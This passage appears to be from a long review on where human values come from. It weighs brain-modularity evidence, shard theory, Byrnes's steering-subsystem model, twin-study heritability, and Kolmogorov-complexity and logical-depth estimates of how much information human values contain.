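Anatomists find the same areas in the same places doing the same things across human brains. Cannell concedes that this seems to favour evolved modularity. If an engineer trains an artificial network twice from different random starting connection strengths, the units that do a particular job usually end up in different positions. We might expect a cortex that started out blank to vary as much from person to person.

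Cannell attributes the regularity to location, arguing that the main visual area always becomes visual because signals from the eyes always arrive there. This works well for the areas where each sense enters the cortex, and the ferret experiments support it, since part of the function moved with the input. It works less well for language, which most people handle mainly in the left half of the brain even though the right half has much the same layout. Makin and Krakauer add that the cortex's map of the body is largely settled by birth, when experience has had little time to shape it.

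Brain injuries provide another test. If one procedure could teach any skill to any part of the cortex, babies who lose some of their cortex should recover well, because they have nearly all their learning ahead of them. Makin and Krakauer report that recovery from strokes around the time of birth is often poor, and that most of these children have lifelong disabilities. Some develop normal language after damage to the left hemisphere by using the matching areas on the right, but those areas also take part in language in healthy people, so they aren't learning an unrelated function.

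Mice show something similar on a small scale. Each whisker has its own patch of cortex. In one experiment that Makin and Krakauer describe, researchers destroyed a single patch, and no new cells in the neighbouring patches began responding to that whisker. Cells there that already responded to it became more responsive, but only after the researchers plucked all the other whiskers so that the mouse had to rely on it.

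On brain injuries, Cannell replies that destroying hardware also destroys the software on it, whether learned or innate. This explains why an adult loses speech after a stroke, but not why an injured newborn fails to learn skills it never had. A better reply is that severe strokes also destroy the connections between brain areas, and any learner would struggle without those. The injuries are therefore strong evidence against the idea that every part of the cortex is interchangeable, but only weak evidence against a general learning procedure that needs the right inputs and connections.

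A foal can walk, run and follow its mother within a few hours of birth, which leaves it little time to learn how. Cannell attributes such skills mostly to innate circuits in the brainstem, an older structure below the cortex, and says that small or short-lived animals rely on them more because they have less time to learn. Horses are neither small nor short-lived, so that can't be the whole explanation. With this answer Cannell can keep the hypothesis as a claim about the cortex, but he also concedes that a genome can build elaborate, ready-to-use circuits when an animal needs them early enough.

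People may have subtler specialisations. In an experiment by New and colleagues, described in a 2013 review by Cosmides and Tooby, volunteers viewed two rapidly alternating photographs that differed in one detail. They noticed changes to animals faster and more accurately than changes to vehicles. Control tests ruled out simple visual features and how interesting the objects seemed as explanations. People who cross busy streets have much more practice watching vehicles than wild animals, and more reason to watch them, so practice alone should have favoured vehicles. But a small built-in bias toward watching animals would be enough to explain the result, and a universal learner could have one.

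Experience changes what a piece of cortex responds to, but within limits that depend on its connections and on structure already present early in life. This is compatible with a quite simple learning rule that is the same everywhere, but nobody has yet identified such a rule. Cannell himself says there is little consensus on how the brain does what the error-driven update rule does in artificial networks.

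### Pope's argument from machine learning

Quintin Pope draws a conclusion about values from the same developments in AI that encouraged Cannell. The AI alignment podcast AXRP (2023) introduces him as a leading researcher behind shard theory, which explains human values as influences on decisions, built up by simple rewards over a lifetime. Pope thinks many people in AI alignment came to see human value learning as complex before modern neural networks existed. At the time, it was natural to expect the brain's learning procedure to be about as intricate as the immune system, with many adjustments that evolution had made for life on the savanna.

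Pope's example of this attitude is Yudkowsky, who marvelled that Einstein could do physics with a brain adapted to chasing deer and arguing over shares of the meat. Pope agrees that a learning procedure tuned closely to the savanna would do badly at physics. Since people do physics, he concludes that their learning procedure isn't tuned that closely. Cosmides and Tooby would answer that people can also skateboard, using a sense of balance that evolved for walking. But physics has less in common with hunting deer than skateboarding has with walking, so the example favours Pope, even if it doesn't show which parts of the brain are general.

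Pope's main evidence is that engineers keep getting better results from simple designs with more data and computing power than from elaborate, hand-tuned ones, a pattern AI researchers call the "bitter lesson". He thinks simple learning procedures, like simple hypotheses, tend to hold up better on new cases. If so, evolution should have found a simple learning procedure too.

Evolution had different constraints, though. An AI company can buy more data, but a young animal has to learn quickly to survive, so built-in assumptions are more useful to the animal. A critic replied to Cannell that networks need enormous numbers of examples while people need few, which suggests that people start with stronger assumptions. Cannell thinks such comparisons are difficult. An adult who picks up a video game quickly has already spent decades learning to see and move, so part of the advantage comes from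 earlier learning. Earlier learning can't explain what newborns do, but it makes quick learning in adults poor evidence of innate knowledge.

Pope also points out that networks of different designs often end up with similar internal representations when trained on similar data. An image altered to fool one network will often fool another. The details of a learner's design therefore seem to matter less than one might think, so an engineer might not need to copy all the details of the brain's design.

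The networks in these comparisons are usually trained on the same data and have similar goals. Their representations can diverge when their goals do, as Gupta and Dobs found with face-like objects. Convergence is good evidence that another learner could acquire human concepts, but much weaker evidence that it would acquire human preferences.

Pope also argues that language models share human weaknesses. Yudkowsky had presented people's trouble with multiplying three-digit numbers in their heads as a sign that evolution designed the brain badly. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was also terrible at multiplication, even though it did not evolve on the savanna. Pope considers this a remarkable coincidence unless human learning resembles learning in general.

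The example is out of date as a description of AI, because current models do far better at arithmetic, especially when they write out the intermediate steps or run a program. People also do better with pencil and paper, so this improvement doesn't break the parallel. But the parallel was always weak evidence that the two systems learn alike, because long multiplication requires many exact steps in order, and almost any system not built for calculation will find it hard to do them all at once. The shared difficulty does undermine Yudkowsky's use of the example, because a system with no ancestral environment had it too.

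Pope distinguishes the complexity of a brain from the complexity of the learning procedure it runs. The face recogniser's update rule takes one line, and it is still simple even though it usually runs on chips with billions of transistors and relies on software far longer than the rule. Similarly, the brain's cell types, chemical messengers and blood supply might mostly be equipment for carrying out a simple procedure. If so, an engineer who knew the procedure could leave that equipment out.

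It is hard to know in advance which parts of the brain's biology are only hardware for running its learning rule. An engineer can run the same rule on a different computer chip and check that the result is the same, but nobody can yet do this with a brain. A hormone that changes how readily a teenager learns from friends could look like a hardware detail but affect what the teenager ends up caring about.

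### Learning to see and learning to want

Pope accepts that some brain regions are specialised but rejects the assumption that value learning depends on enormous further complexity. The experiments with ferrets and echolocators barely test that assumption. The surgeons changed the signals that reached the ferrets' auditory cortex but left alone the circuits that make food pleasant and injury painful. The blind men learned to find lamp posts by ear, but their reasons for not wanting to walk into them were presumably the same as anyone else's.

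Cannell himself says that most of the genome's complexity goes into specifying the learning machinery and the reward circuits, and that the brain must start with some version of what counts as good. In his example, a baby starts with a few simple taste preferences, and years of feedback from digestion and mood turn them into an adult's taste for coffee and beer. The procedure that refines these preferences may be general, but it needs them as a starting point.

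Some of the best evidence for evolved modularity comes from research on learning. Cosmides and Tooby cite the psychologist John Garcia, whose experiments showed that rats learn to avoid the taste of a meal if they fall ill afterwards, even hours later. They hardly learn to avoid a light or noise that accompanied the meal, although they readily associate lights and noises with an electric shock. A learning procedure that treated all signals alike would not explain this difference.

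A general learner could still produce Garcia's results if it started with a short instruction to attribute nausea to what it ate. One such instruction would add little complexity to the process, but thousands would make it complex. Experiments that reroute an animal's vision can't show how many there are, because the instructions concern what the animal seeks and avoids.

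## How much of human values is built in by the genome?

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks that people have many innate instructions about what to seek and avoid, and that these sit in one small part of the brain. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. In his account, its outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and contains circuits that come more or less ready-made from the genome. These circuits run the reflexes that have to work the first time and send the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

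This would explain how similar learners come to want different things. A squirrel's cortex learns in roughly the same way as a human's, but in Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, while the human's rewards high social status. Programmers can likewise train the same learning procedure to play chess or Go by rewarding wins in that game.

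Byrnes thinks that goals such as getting out of debt grow out of innate drives and learned concepts together. No innate circuit refers to debt, because people have to learn what debt is, but he thinks the concept would not motivate anyone without the right drives. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can correctly answer questions about honour and fairness without caring about the answers. He infers that their innate social drives are set differently from other people's. His evidence comes partly from knowing a couple of them well, and an unusual childhood could explain some cases. Still, their example suggests that a person can learn the concepts without acquiring the values.

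If Byrnes is right, most of the complexity of the process could be in the steering subsystem. Counts of brain cell types provide some evidence for this. Recent atlases of the whole mouse brain, which sort cells by their active genes, found the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex and the other learning regions mostly repeat the same types. Neuroscientists had expected the most variety in the cortex, and one estimated that it had as many as 1,000 types.

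*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review that has not yet passed peer review, uses Byrnes's division to explain the pattern. A larger learner needs more copies of the same parts, much as a larger artificial network needs more units, but each innate behaviour solves its own problem and needs its own circuit. To swallow, for example, an animal has to move dozens of muscles in the right order and with the right timing to keep food out of the airway.

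We can't infer the number of drives from the number of cell types in these regions, because some unknown share of the cell types must serve functions like swallowing, breathing and temperature control, which nobody would count as values. Other cells there clearly do affect what an animal wants. Chen and Macosko cite rodent experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itch, nausea or the state that social isolation brings on. The atlases are therefore good evidence about where most of the special-purpose design is, but they don't show how much of it concerns values.

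The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone makes a related case in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have hardly explored which signals to train on. The face networks had a single measure of error, or loss function, called L. In the interview *Adam Marblestone*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that evolution may have built "a lot of complexity into the loss functions", with different ones for different brain areas and stages of development.

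His best example is birdsong. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Certain dopamine neurons (cells that carry reward signals) respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised one or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, its brain suppresses these responses. The reward therefore depends on a memory and on whether the bird is courting, which makes it more sophisticated than a fixed response to a sweet taste. But the song comes from the older bird. The innate instruction might be as short as "copy the song you heard when young, except while courting", even if the circuits that carry it out are elaborate.

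Marblestone draws on Byrnes's theory and earlier cell-counting work by Chen, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. He also says the details of the theory are far from validated.

### Can the genome point to a learned concept?

Mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, which usually means a diving bird. The genome can build this reaction because signals from the eye reach the brainstem by a predictable route. Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Quintin Pope, argues that the genome can't build a reaction to an abstract concept such as death.

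*Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) starts with a programmer who wants to make an AI value trees by rewarding it when the number of trees in its picture of the world goes up. The AI will probably form some concept of a tree during training, but nobody can tell beforehand which connections will hold that concept, so the programmer can't write the code that reads it.

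The same obstacle applies to fear of death. People have to learn what death is, and they probably store the concept in the cortex, where Turner thinks the fine wiring starts out random. The concept therefore ends up in different cells in different people. A circuit that made someone afraid whenever they thought about death would have to connect to those cells, but their location depends on events long after conception. Turner concludes that the genome can't specify such a circuit. By the same reasoning, it can't specify one that detects thoughts about family, cheating on a partner or somebody's higher status.

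The concept of a person may form in roughly the same place in everyone, since everyone learns to see edges before shapes and shapes before people. Turner answers that the cortex develops very differently in people born blind. A circuit that relied on the usual location would miss the concept in them, yet they still care about others. This answer is weaker if Makin and Krakauer are right that blindness mostly amplifies existing signals, because the concept might then still form in the usual place.

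Turner has also become less confident. In 2022, his estimate of the chance that the genome reaches several such mental events varied between 3% and 8%. He raised it to 30% in October 2024, after researchers found a way to train a network so that it stores chosen parts of what it learns in a chosen region. If programmers can reserve a place for a concept before the network learns it, perhaps a genome can do the same for a brain, although nobody has shown that ours does.

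A commenter on Turner's essay replied that a genome could pick out a concept with a handful of examples, without encoding its location in the brain. For instance, the genome could encode ten compressed pictures of trees, and some mechanism in the mature brain could then find the cell that responded most strongly to them. The commenter didn't think this literally happens, but wanted to show that a rough pointer is enough. The genome could similarly pick out death as whatever follows severe illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to act. None of these clues defines death, but together they might distinguish it from all of a person's other concepts.

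Turner granted that this is possible in principle, but compared it to ideas for aligning AI that sound plausible until tried. He added that illness and unconsciousness are also learned concepts, so they would be just as hard for the genome to locate. Another participant pointed out that adults often have to explain to children that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. If the aversion were innate, children should acquire it as soon as they grasped the concept. People can also work out that death is bad from the other things they want, without a gene for that specific aversion.

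The commenter conceded that the fear of death might come from other fears, and expected only a few concepts to have hard-coded links. Both sides therefore agree that the genome doesn't contain a long list of attitudes to abstract things, but disagree about whether it contains a short one.

Byrnes has proposed a way for innate signals to reach learned concepts that avoids the problem of location. It relies on circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Each one receives input from many cells in the learning subsystem and keeps the inputs that help it predict one signal, such as the signal to flinch. A standard rule for training a predictor shows how this could work. Let s be 1 when the flinch signal comes and 0 otherwise, let xᵢ be the activity of learned cell i, and let wᵢ be the strength of its connection to the predictor. The prediction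 and the update are

ŝ = Σ wᵢxᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η · (s − ŝ) · xᵢ

Suppose a dog bites a boy who is playing with a ball in the garden. Three of his learned cells are active, for "dog", "ball" and "garden". If every w starts at zero and η is 0.2, all three connections rise to 0.2. The next day he plays with the ball in the garden and no dog comes. The prediction is 0.4, no flinch follows, and the connections for "ball" and "garden" drop to 0.12. After ten such days they are close to zero, while "dog" is still at 0.2. The same would have happened wherever the "dog" cell had formed, so the genome didn't have to contain anything about dogs.

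Fear of death is harder to explain by this mechanism, because nobody can learn it from having died. The fear would have to spread from related experiences, such as choking or losing a grandparent, or come from reasoning about what death would take away. Byrnes himself doubts that people are wired to fear death.

A later critic of Turner's essay made a similar point about the body. Circuits for fear and hunger evolved long before the cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting the bodily signals those circuits produce. Its concepts are therefore tied to the circuits from the start, which is why the thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can make the heart race. Turner accepted that the genome may have more access than he had supposed, but knew of no evidence that this access extends to abstract concepts. The racing heart doesn't settle the question, because a fear learned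 entirely from experience would also cause it.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues that if the inaccessibility argument were sound, the genome couldn't build a spine or a retina either. Genetic variants build slightly different bodies, and the variants whose bodies work better spread, so evolution never has to inspect a finished organ and copy its design back into the genes. But a spine develops in much the same way whatever a person experiences, while a person's concept of death depends on what they learn. The inaccessibility argument concerns what a ready-made circuit can connect to, and it allows evolution to favour people who avoid dying.

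Miller also mentions jumping spiders, whose extra eyes detect predators behind them. He considers this a fear of death built into the spider's body. Turner agrees that evolution has produced many adaptations like this. A spider can avoid being eaten without any concept of death, so the two partly mean different things by an innate fear of death.

### From a friend's smile to a friendship

Shard theory is an attempt to explain how people come to value things that the genome can't directly specify. Pope and Turner use "shard" to mean a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Turner worked, illustrates the theory with the example of a friend's smile.

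Someone tells a joke, and their friend smiles. Seeing the smile activates the joke-teller's reward centre, a response the genome could build in because a smile is a visible pattern. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to meet the friend and the idea of telling the joke. AI researchers call this step credit assignment. The next time the friend is nearby, those thoughts come more easily, and the joke-teller is more likely to spend time with the friend. This creates a lasting disposition toward that friend, which CHAI calls a "friendship-shard".

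Pope and Turner's other example shows how a disposition can extend beyond the situation in which it first formed. A baby who likes the taste of juice first learns to grab a pouch in front of it. Later it learns to move around to reach one, and then to keep track of where one might be. Similarly, someone whose friend has moved abroad can look up flights even though the friend isn't there to smile at them. In both examples, the genome supplies only a crude reward, and what the person ends up caring about comes from experience.

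The friendship example doesn't explain why people come to care about their friends as well as flatter them. If a smile were the only reward, the brain would also strengthen flattery and well-told lies, since these often get a smile. People do learn to flatter, but many also care how a friend is doing when the friend is out of sight or looks miserable. Either the ordinary course of a friendship rewards concern more reliably than flattery, or people have other social drives that favour concern. The second explanation requires the genome to specify more than the example assumes.

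*Shard Theory* assesses whether shard theory is true of humans and compares it with psychological and neuroscientific accounts of learning. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, the gradual learning of responses through reward and punishment. But it criticises the theory for leaving out top-down influences, which can make value learning less local. A woman who hears that her friend has been stealing from her may stop caring for him within an hour, even though he has always smiled at her. Pope and Turner could reply that her other values, such as honesty, cause this change. If so, values can reshape one another without a new reward for each change.

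When several shards are active, each one in effect bids for the plans it favours. One reader noticed that neuroscientists describe decisions in lampreys, a primitive fish, in much the same way. Separate brain regions bid for fleeing, mating or tracking prey, and the striatum lets the strongest bid control the muscles. This makes it more plausible that brains choose by competition, but not that the competitors are learned, since a lamprey might be born with all of its options.

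### What the twin studies show

Miller's main objection to shard theory is that people's values are heritable. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation within one population that comes from genetic differences:

h² = V_G / V_P

Here V_P is the total variance of the trait and V_G is the part due to genes. Researchers often estimate h² by comparing identical twins, who have nearly all their genes in common, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If r_I and r_F are the correlations within the two kinds of pair, then roughly

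h² ≈ 2 · (r_I − r_F)

If identical twins' political views correlated at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, for example, the heritability would be 0.4.

Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family typically made a negligible difference. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40%, and an analysis of 134 studies found a similar figure for the main personality traits. He also lists religiosity, moral intuitions, food preferences and attitudes to dishonesty as heritable. He thinks these findings contradict a theory in which everyone starts with the same few crude drives and learns the rest from experience.

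He adds that if genes only set up the reward system before birth, their influence should fade as people gather experience. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and helpful behaviour also becomes more heritable between the ages of two and seven. Personality, by contrast, becomes slightly less heritable with age.

Pope and Turner don't think their theory predicts low heritability. Before looking closely, they had guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. Their theory concerns how genes produce this variation. Turner's example is mathematical ability, which is heritable even though our ancestors had no use for algebra. He suggests that genes affect learning settings, like the step size η in the face recogniser, in the brain regions that end up doing mathematics, and might also affect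 how those regions first connect. Similar differences could make one person more conservative than another without any gene that refers to politics.

Byrnes adds that people may differ in their innate rewards. In his example, Alice has drives that would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but she has a sheltered childhood and doesn't hear any. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, and she adopts the ideas that suit her drives, so her genes predict her politics better at forty than at ten. He also thinks the drives themselves change with age, as sexual desire does at puberty. Both effects would make heritability rise over a lifetime, so the rise is compatible with a theory built on rewards and learning.

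Heritability can't show how much of human values the genome specifies, because it measures only how much of the variation among people comes from genetic differences. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, and most of the variation in the number of legs comes from accidents and surgery, so its heritability is close to zero even though the genome builds legs. A trait can also be heritable without having its own instruction in the genome. Miller lists voter turnout as heritable, but elections are far too recent for evolution to have produced a separate instruction about them, so genes must affect turnout through something more general.

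Thousands of genetic variants affect height, which is a single number. The innate part of human values could likewise be simple even if thousands of variants contribute to it. Those variants could all be adjusting a few settings, such as how rewarding a person finds novelty or other people's approval.

The twin studies rule out a strong version of shard theory in which everyone has identical drives and learning settings, and only experience makes people's values differ. They are very weak evidence against the version its proponents defend. But Turner's reply shows only that learning settings could produce the pattern in the twin studies, and nobody in the exchange names a setting that has been shown to do so. One possible test is whether the same genetic differences affect many values at once, which would be more likely if genes act through a few general settings than if they code for each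 value separately. Miller notes that each gene typically influences many traits. This fits general settings a little better, though the same is true of genes throughout the body.

### Estimates of the size of the innate part

Byrnes agrees with much of shard theory but wouldn't call the innate reward circuits crude. He guesses that describing them would take "thousands of lines of pseudocode" (an informal outline of a computer program), while describing everything an adult likes or wants might take millions or billions. He bases the contrast on people having only about 25,000 genes, far fewer than the connections in a brain. Neither number translates directly into lines of code, so his estimates are educated guesses about scale.

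A participant in another forum discussion of alignment made a similar guess in different units. They thought that someone specifying human values in the way humans acquire them would need to hard-code at most 1,000 things, and probably fewer than 100, each about as complicated as a very fuzzy face detector. The participant gave no calculation and was estimating how much a builder would have to supply, which could be less than the genome contains.

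If a fuzzy face detector takes ten lines of pseudocode, 100 to 1,000 of them take 1,000 to 10,000 lines, which is about the range Byrnes has in mind. At fifty lines to a page, that is 20 to 200 pages, far more than the face recogniser's one-line learning rule and far less than a tax code. Byrnes also expects the brain to have hundreds to thousands of Thought Assessors, each tied to a different innate signal. All these figures come from people who think about the brain in similar ways, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

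Researchers have counted the kinds of training signal only in much simpler animals. According to Asterisk, fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. These respond to different combinations of the fly's internal state and outside cues, and send signals to different compartments of its main learning centre. People presumably have more kinds of training signal than flies, but nobody knows how many more.

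Even a couple of crude innate detectors could start off a good deal of social learning. Marblestone describes a model from 2012 that begins with an innate detector for one thing setting another in motion. The thing that causes the motion is usually a hand, so an infant can use the detector to learn to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so an infant who can find hands and faces can then learn where others are looking. This helps the infant attend to the same things as its parents and imitate them. The model doesn't show that infants actually learn this way.

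Some drives matter more than others to someone who wants to reproduce human values. Byrnes thinks any brain-like AI would need some form of curiosity early in training, and perhaps a drive to attend to speech and other human activity. He expects these to be fairly easy to build, since software can already detect speech in a recording. But an AI could become highly intelligent without sympathy, guilt or a sense of fairness, as some sociopaths do, so its builders would have to add these on purpose, and nobody has worked out the circuits behind them in enough detail to write them as code. In 2025 Byrnes called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions, and in early 2026 he still described an innate drive for altruism as an unsolved problem.

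## How a simple process can produce complex values

Suppose Byrnes is right that a description of the innate drives would fit in a short book. What people value might still take far longer to describe, because the drives act on a lifetime of experience. The theory of Kolmogorov complexity limits how much longer:

K(V) ≤ K(P) + K(D) + K(N) + c

V stands for one person's values, P for the process (the learning procedure and innate drives), D for the person's experience, and N for chance. The last term, c, is the length of the few instructions that run P on D and N.

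We can prove this by joining the shortest programs for P, D and N end to end and adding instructions that run the first on the other two. The combined program outputs V, so the shortest program for V can't be longer than it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, for a procedure f and an input x.

Yudkowsky's illustrative figure for the shortest description of V is 13,333 bits. If P needs only 5,000, someone with a complete description of P would still need at least about 8,300 more bits to write down V. If 8,000 were enough, those plus the 5,000 for P would describe V in 13,000 bits, which is less than the minimum. The remaining bits must come from experience or chance, the only other inputs to V.

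These numbers only illustrate the subtraction. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, warn that an exact value for the K of a single object means little, because changing the programming language can add or remove a fixed number of bits. That could make a big difference for an object of only 13,333 bits.

A larger P would also change the result. A thousand lines of pseudocode with thirty characters each come to 240,000 bits before compression, so a process of that size could supply every bit of a 13,333-bit V. It might not, because much of P might concern things that don't affect what a person values, such as how quickly a flinch fades. But on Byrnes's much larger estimate for everything an adult likes or wants, nearly all of the information in V must come from experience or chance.

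The inequality gives only a maximum, and V may be far below it. A process can discard information, as when eight years of bargaining over a river end in a one-line clause. Most of what a person sees in a lifetime probably has no effect on their values. The terms on the right also overlap. Much of a child's experience consists of other people, whose behaviour reflects nearly the same innate drives, so describing D takes fewer bits once P is known. For two objects, Grünwald and Vitányi give the equality K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x*), up to a constant, where x* is the shortest program for x and the last term counts only the bits that y adds.

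### Which bits people share

The source of a bit affects how many people have it. Nearly everyone has the bits that come from the genome and from experiences every child has, such as depending on adults for years, getting hurt, getting tired, and wanting things that other people won't hand over. Bits from local culture, such as which animals one may eat or whether a young person should look an elder in the eye, vary from place to place. Bits from chance events can belong to a single person, such as a lifelong love of boats that began with one afternoon on a lake.

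To see what this does to the count, suppose that a woman in Lagos and a man in Helsinki each have values of 13,333 bits. Say that 5,000 come from the process, 6,000 from experiences common to all childhoods, and 2,333 from local culture and accident. Describing the two separately takes 26,666 bits. Describing them together takes 11,000 for the common part and 2,333 for each person's remainder, or 15,666. The difference of 11,000 bits is what Grünwald and Vitányi call the mutual information of the two objects:

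I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

The split is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. It also isn't exact, because genomes differ a little between people and the twin studies found that these differences affect values. But it shows why a dispute between two cultures is poor evidence about how much they have in common. People argue about the 2,333 bits and rarely mention the 11,000, because they already agree on things like burns being bad.

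If a chance mutation made some distant ancestor enjoy rhythm and then spread to everyone, it now counts under P rather than N. The genome can therefore contain a lot of information that arose by chance, and a bit that everybody shares may be as arbitrary as one that only one person has.

You could learn the shared bits from almost any group of people, but you could learn the local ones only from the people who have them or from records those people left. The local bits aren't less important for being local. Many people would give up a good deal of comfort for their religion, and which religion they have depends heavily on where they grew up.

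### The genome as a limit

The size of the human genome doesn't necessarily limit how complex human values can be, even though values come from brains and genomes build brains. The genome has 3.1 billion letters at 2 bits each, so it holds about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a LessWrong post, works this out through a thought experiment about a computer of unlimited power. Its operators give it the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed a farming society, some basic biochemistry, and facts about the Earth's climate, perhaps ten gigabytes in all. The computer simulates people and then whole societies, and the operators experiment on them until they know what people value as precisely as they like. The post adds that much human DNA probably does very little, so the upper limit on the complexity of human values could be ten or a hundred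 times lower.

In this thought experiment, the simulation produces people's experience, so no one has to supply it. The simulated people grow up, talk to one another and found their own cultures. Those cultures would differ from ours and wouldn't include Ramadan or the World Cup, so the post leaves history and social context out of its claim. For the values of real people, the sum must again include K(D) and K(N).

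A commenter on another post, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, makes the same objection in terms of machine learning. The post argues that evolution shaped human motivation through a few narrow channels. The commenter replies that values can take much longer to describe than the reward function that trained them, because the training data also shape those values and have a very long description.

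The genome limit is more defensible as a limit on P alone, but it is too loose to settle whether values take a page or a small library to describe. The limit of 6.2 billion bits is about 465,000 times Yudkowsky's illustrative figure of 13,333 bits and six times the top of his range. Even if 99% of the genome were irrelevant, the remaining 62 million bits would allow a description more than 4,000 times as long as his figure.

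### Can people value what they can't represent?

The brain sets a different limit. To prefer one outcome to another, a person must be able to tell them apart, so their values can't be more complex than what they can represent. This limit has an advantage over the genome limit because an adult's brain already includes the effects of experience.

How tight it is depends on what "represent" means. If it means that people can state or understand the difference, the premise is false. Most people find one melody sad and another cheerful without knowing why, because they judge with mental machinery they can't inspect. A description of their values has to include that machinery, or something that produces the same judgements.

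If "represent" means only that something in the brain responds to the difference, the premise is close to true by definition. In that case, the complexity of values is limited by the capacity of the brain, which has far more connections than the genome has bits. The brain must also hold language, memory and every practical skill, so values must be well below that limit. The commenter who objected to the genetic argument doubts that human values are particularly simple, but also doubts that they take up all the brain's spare capacity. He points out that any good learning procedure favours simple solutions, because otherwise it would get stuck, so learned values should be somewhat simpler than they could be.

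People also care about things they can refer to but can't describe in detail. A woman can want her great-grandchildren to flourish without knowing what jobs they will have, what illnesses will threaten them or what they will find funny. Her wish is short, but anyone trying to fulfil it would need to know a great deal that she doesn't. The capacity of her brain limits what she stores, but not how much others would have to learn.

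### Few bits and a great deal of computation

All these limits count bits and ignore running time. With the short program that prints the digits of pi, for example, specifying how many digits to print takes about 10 bits for a thousand and 20 for a million. Those ten additional bits make the computer do vastly more work. The extra digits contain almost no new information in Kolmogorov's sense, but a person who needs the 900,000th digit can't get it without a calculation.

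Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, introduced logical depth to measure this work. An object's depth is roughly the time its shortest program takes to produce it. Bennett (2018) explains in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend* that a million ones in a row and a million coin tosses are both shallow, because the shortest program for each finishes quickly. An object is deep only if every short program that produces it takes a long time to run.

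The exact definition allows for programs that are slightly longer than the shortest:

depth_s(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − |p*| < s }

U is a fixed computer, T(p) is the running time of program p, and |p| is its length. The program p* is the shortest one that outputs p itself, so |p| − |p*| is the number of wasted bits in p. The definition takes the fastest program that wastes fewer than s bits. A program that stores a million digits of pi and prints them is fast, but it doesn't count because it wastes more than three million bits.

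Pi is a mild case, because a laptop can compute a million digits in about a second, and chess is a more extreme one. A page or two of code could work out the best move in every possible position by trying every continuation, but no computer could finish running it. The complete table of best moves therefore has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, but a player who has only the code can't use the table.

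AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, found a good approximation to part of that table. Its designers gave it the rules of the game and a learning procedure, both short, but no human games. After playing against itself for thousands of hours of chip time, it was better than any person and had megabytes of learned connection strengths. In the inequality, D was almost empty because P generated all the experience. Finzi and colleagues use this case to argue that Kolmogorov complexity misses something, since by that measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

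Human values could be like this. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett imagines rerunning the history of the Earth with every chance event replaced by the output of a short program that produces random-looking numbers. The complex objects there would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, but about the same depth as if real chance had shaped them. If people evolved in that world, they could have loves and grudges as varied as ours, and a very short program would generate them all. The size of K(V) would then depend on whether the universe contains real chance, and an engineer who used K(V) to decide whether to write down human values by hand would have to settle that question first.

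Arbital imagines a program that re-runs evolution, which would also be short but very slow, and supposes that a Turing machine with about 100 states might be enough. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table. With 100 states and two symbols, the table has 200 entries. Each entry specifies which symbol to write, which way to move, and which state to enter next or whether to halt. That gives 2 × 2 × 101 = 404 possibilities per entry, or about 8.7 bits, so the whole machine takes around 1,700 bits, an eighth of Yudkowsky's figure.

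If a machine that small produces a hundred billion species in a fixed order, a 37-bit number is enough to pick out a suitable one. The machine also has to read the species' values off its brains or behaviour, which is harder, and nobody knows how long a program for that would be. Arbital doesn't claim that such a machine exists. If one does, K(V) is at most about 1,700 bits, even though nobody could run the program.

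The content claim therefore needs a limit on computing power. Let K^T(V) be the length of the shortest program that returns each of V's verdicts within T steps. Increasing T can reduce K^T(V) but never increase it, because any program that met the old limit also meets the new one. The content claim should be that K^T(V) is large for any number of steps a builder could feasibly run. A program that re-runs evolution then doesn't count, however short it is, because it takes too many steps.

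*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* shows how much difference the limit can make. It estimates that a description usable by an AI of roughly human ability would take between 10^8 and 10^12 bytes. The top figure, which is 8 trillion bits or about 1,300 times the genome, allows for a hundred 1,000-page books on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine, ecology and ergonomics. Much of this material is about how to keep people alive and well rather than what they value, so the figure probably overstates V. Still, the practical description may well be longer than the genetic one, because a medical textbook states facts that a simulation would have to derive.

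Limited computing power also removes the guarantee that K(V) is at most the sum of its inputs. The proof relies on a program that computes V by running P on a lifetime of experience. If that run takes longer than T, the program isn't allowed, and the shortest allowed program could be much longer than P, D and N combined.

### Simple rules for an observer with limited time

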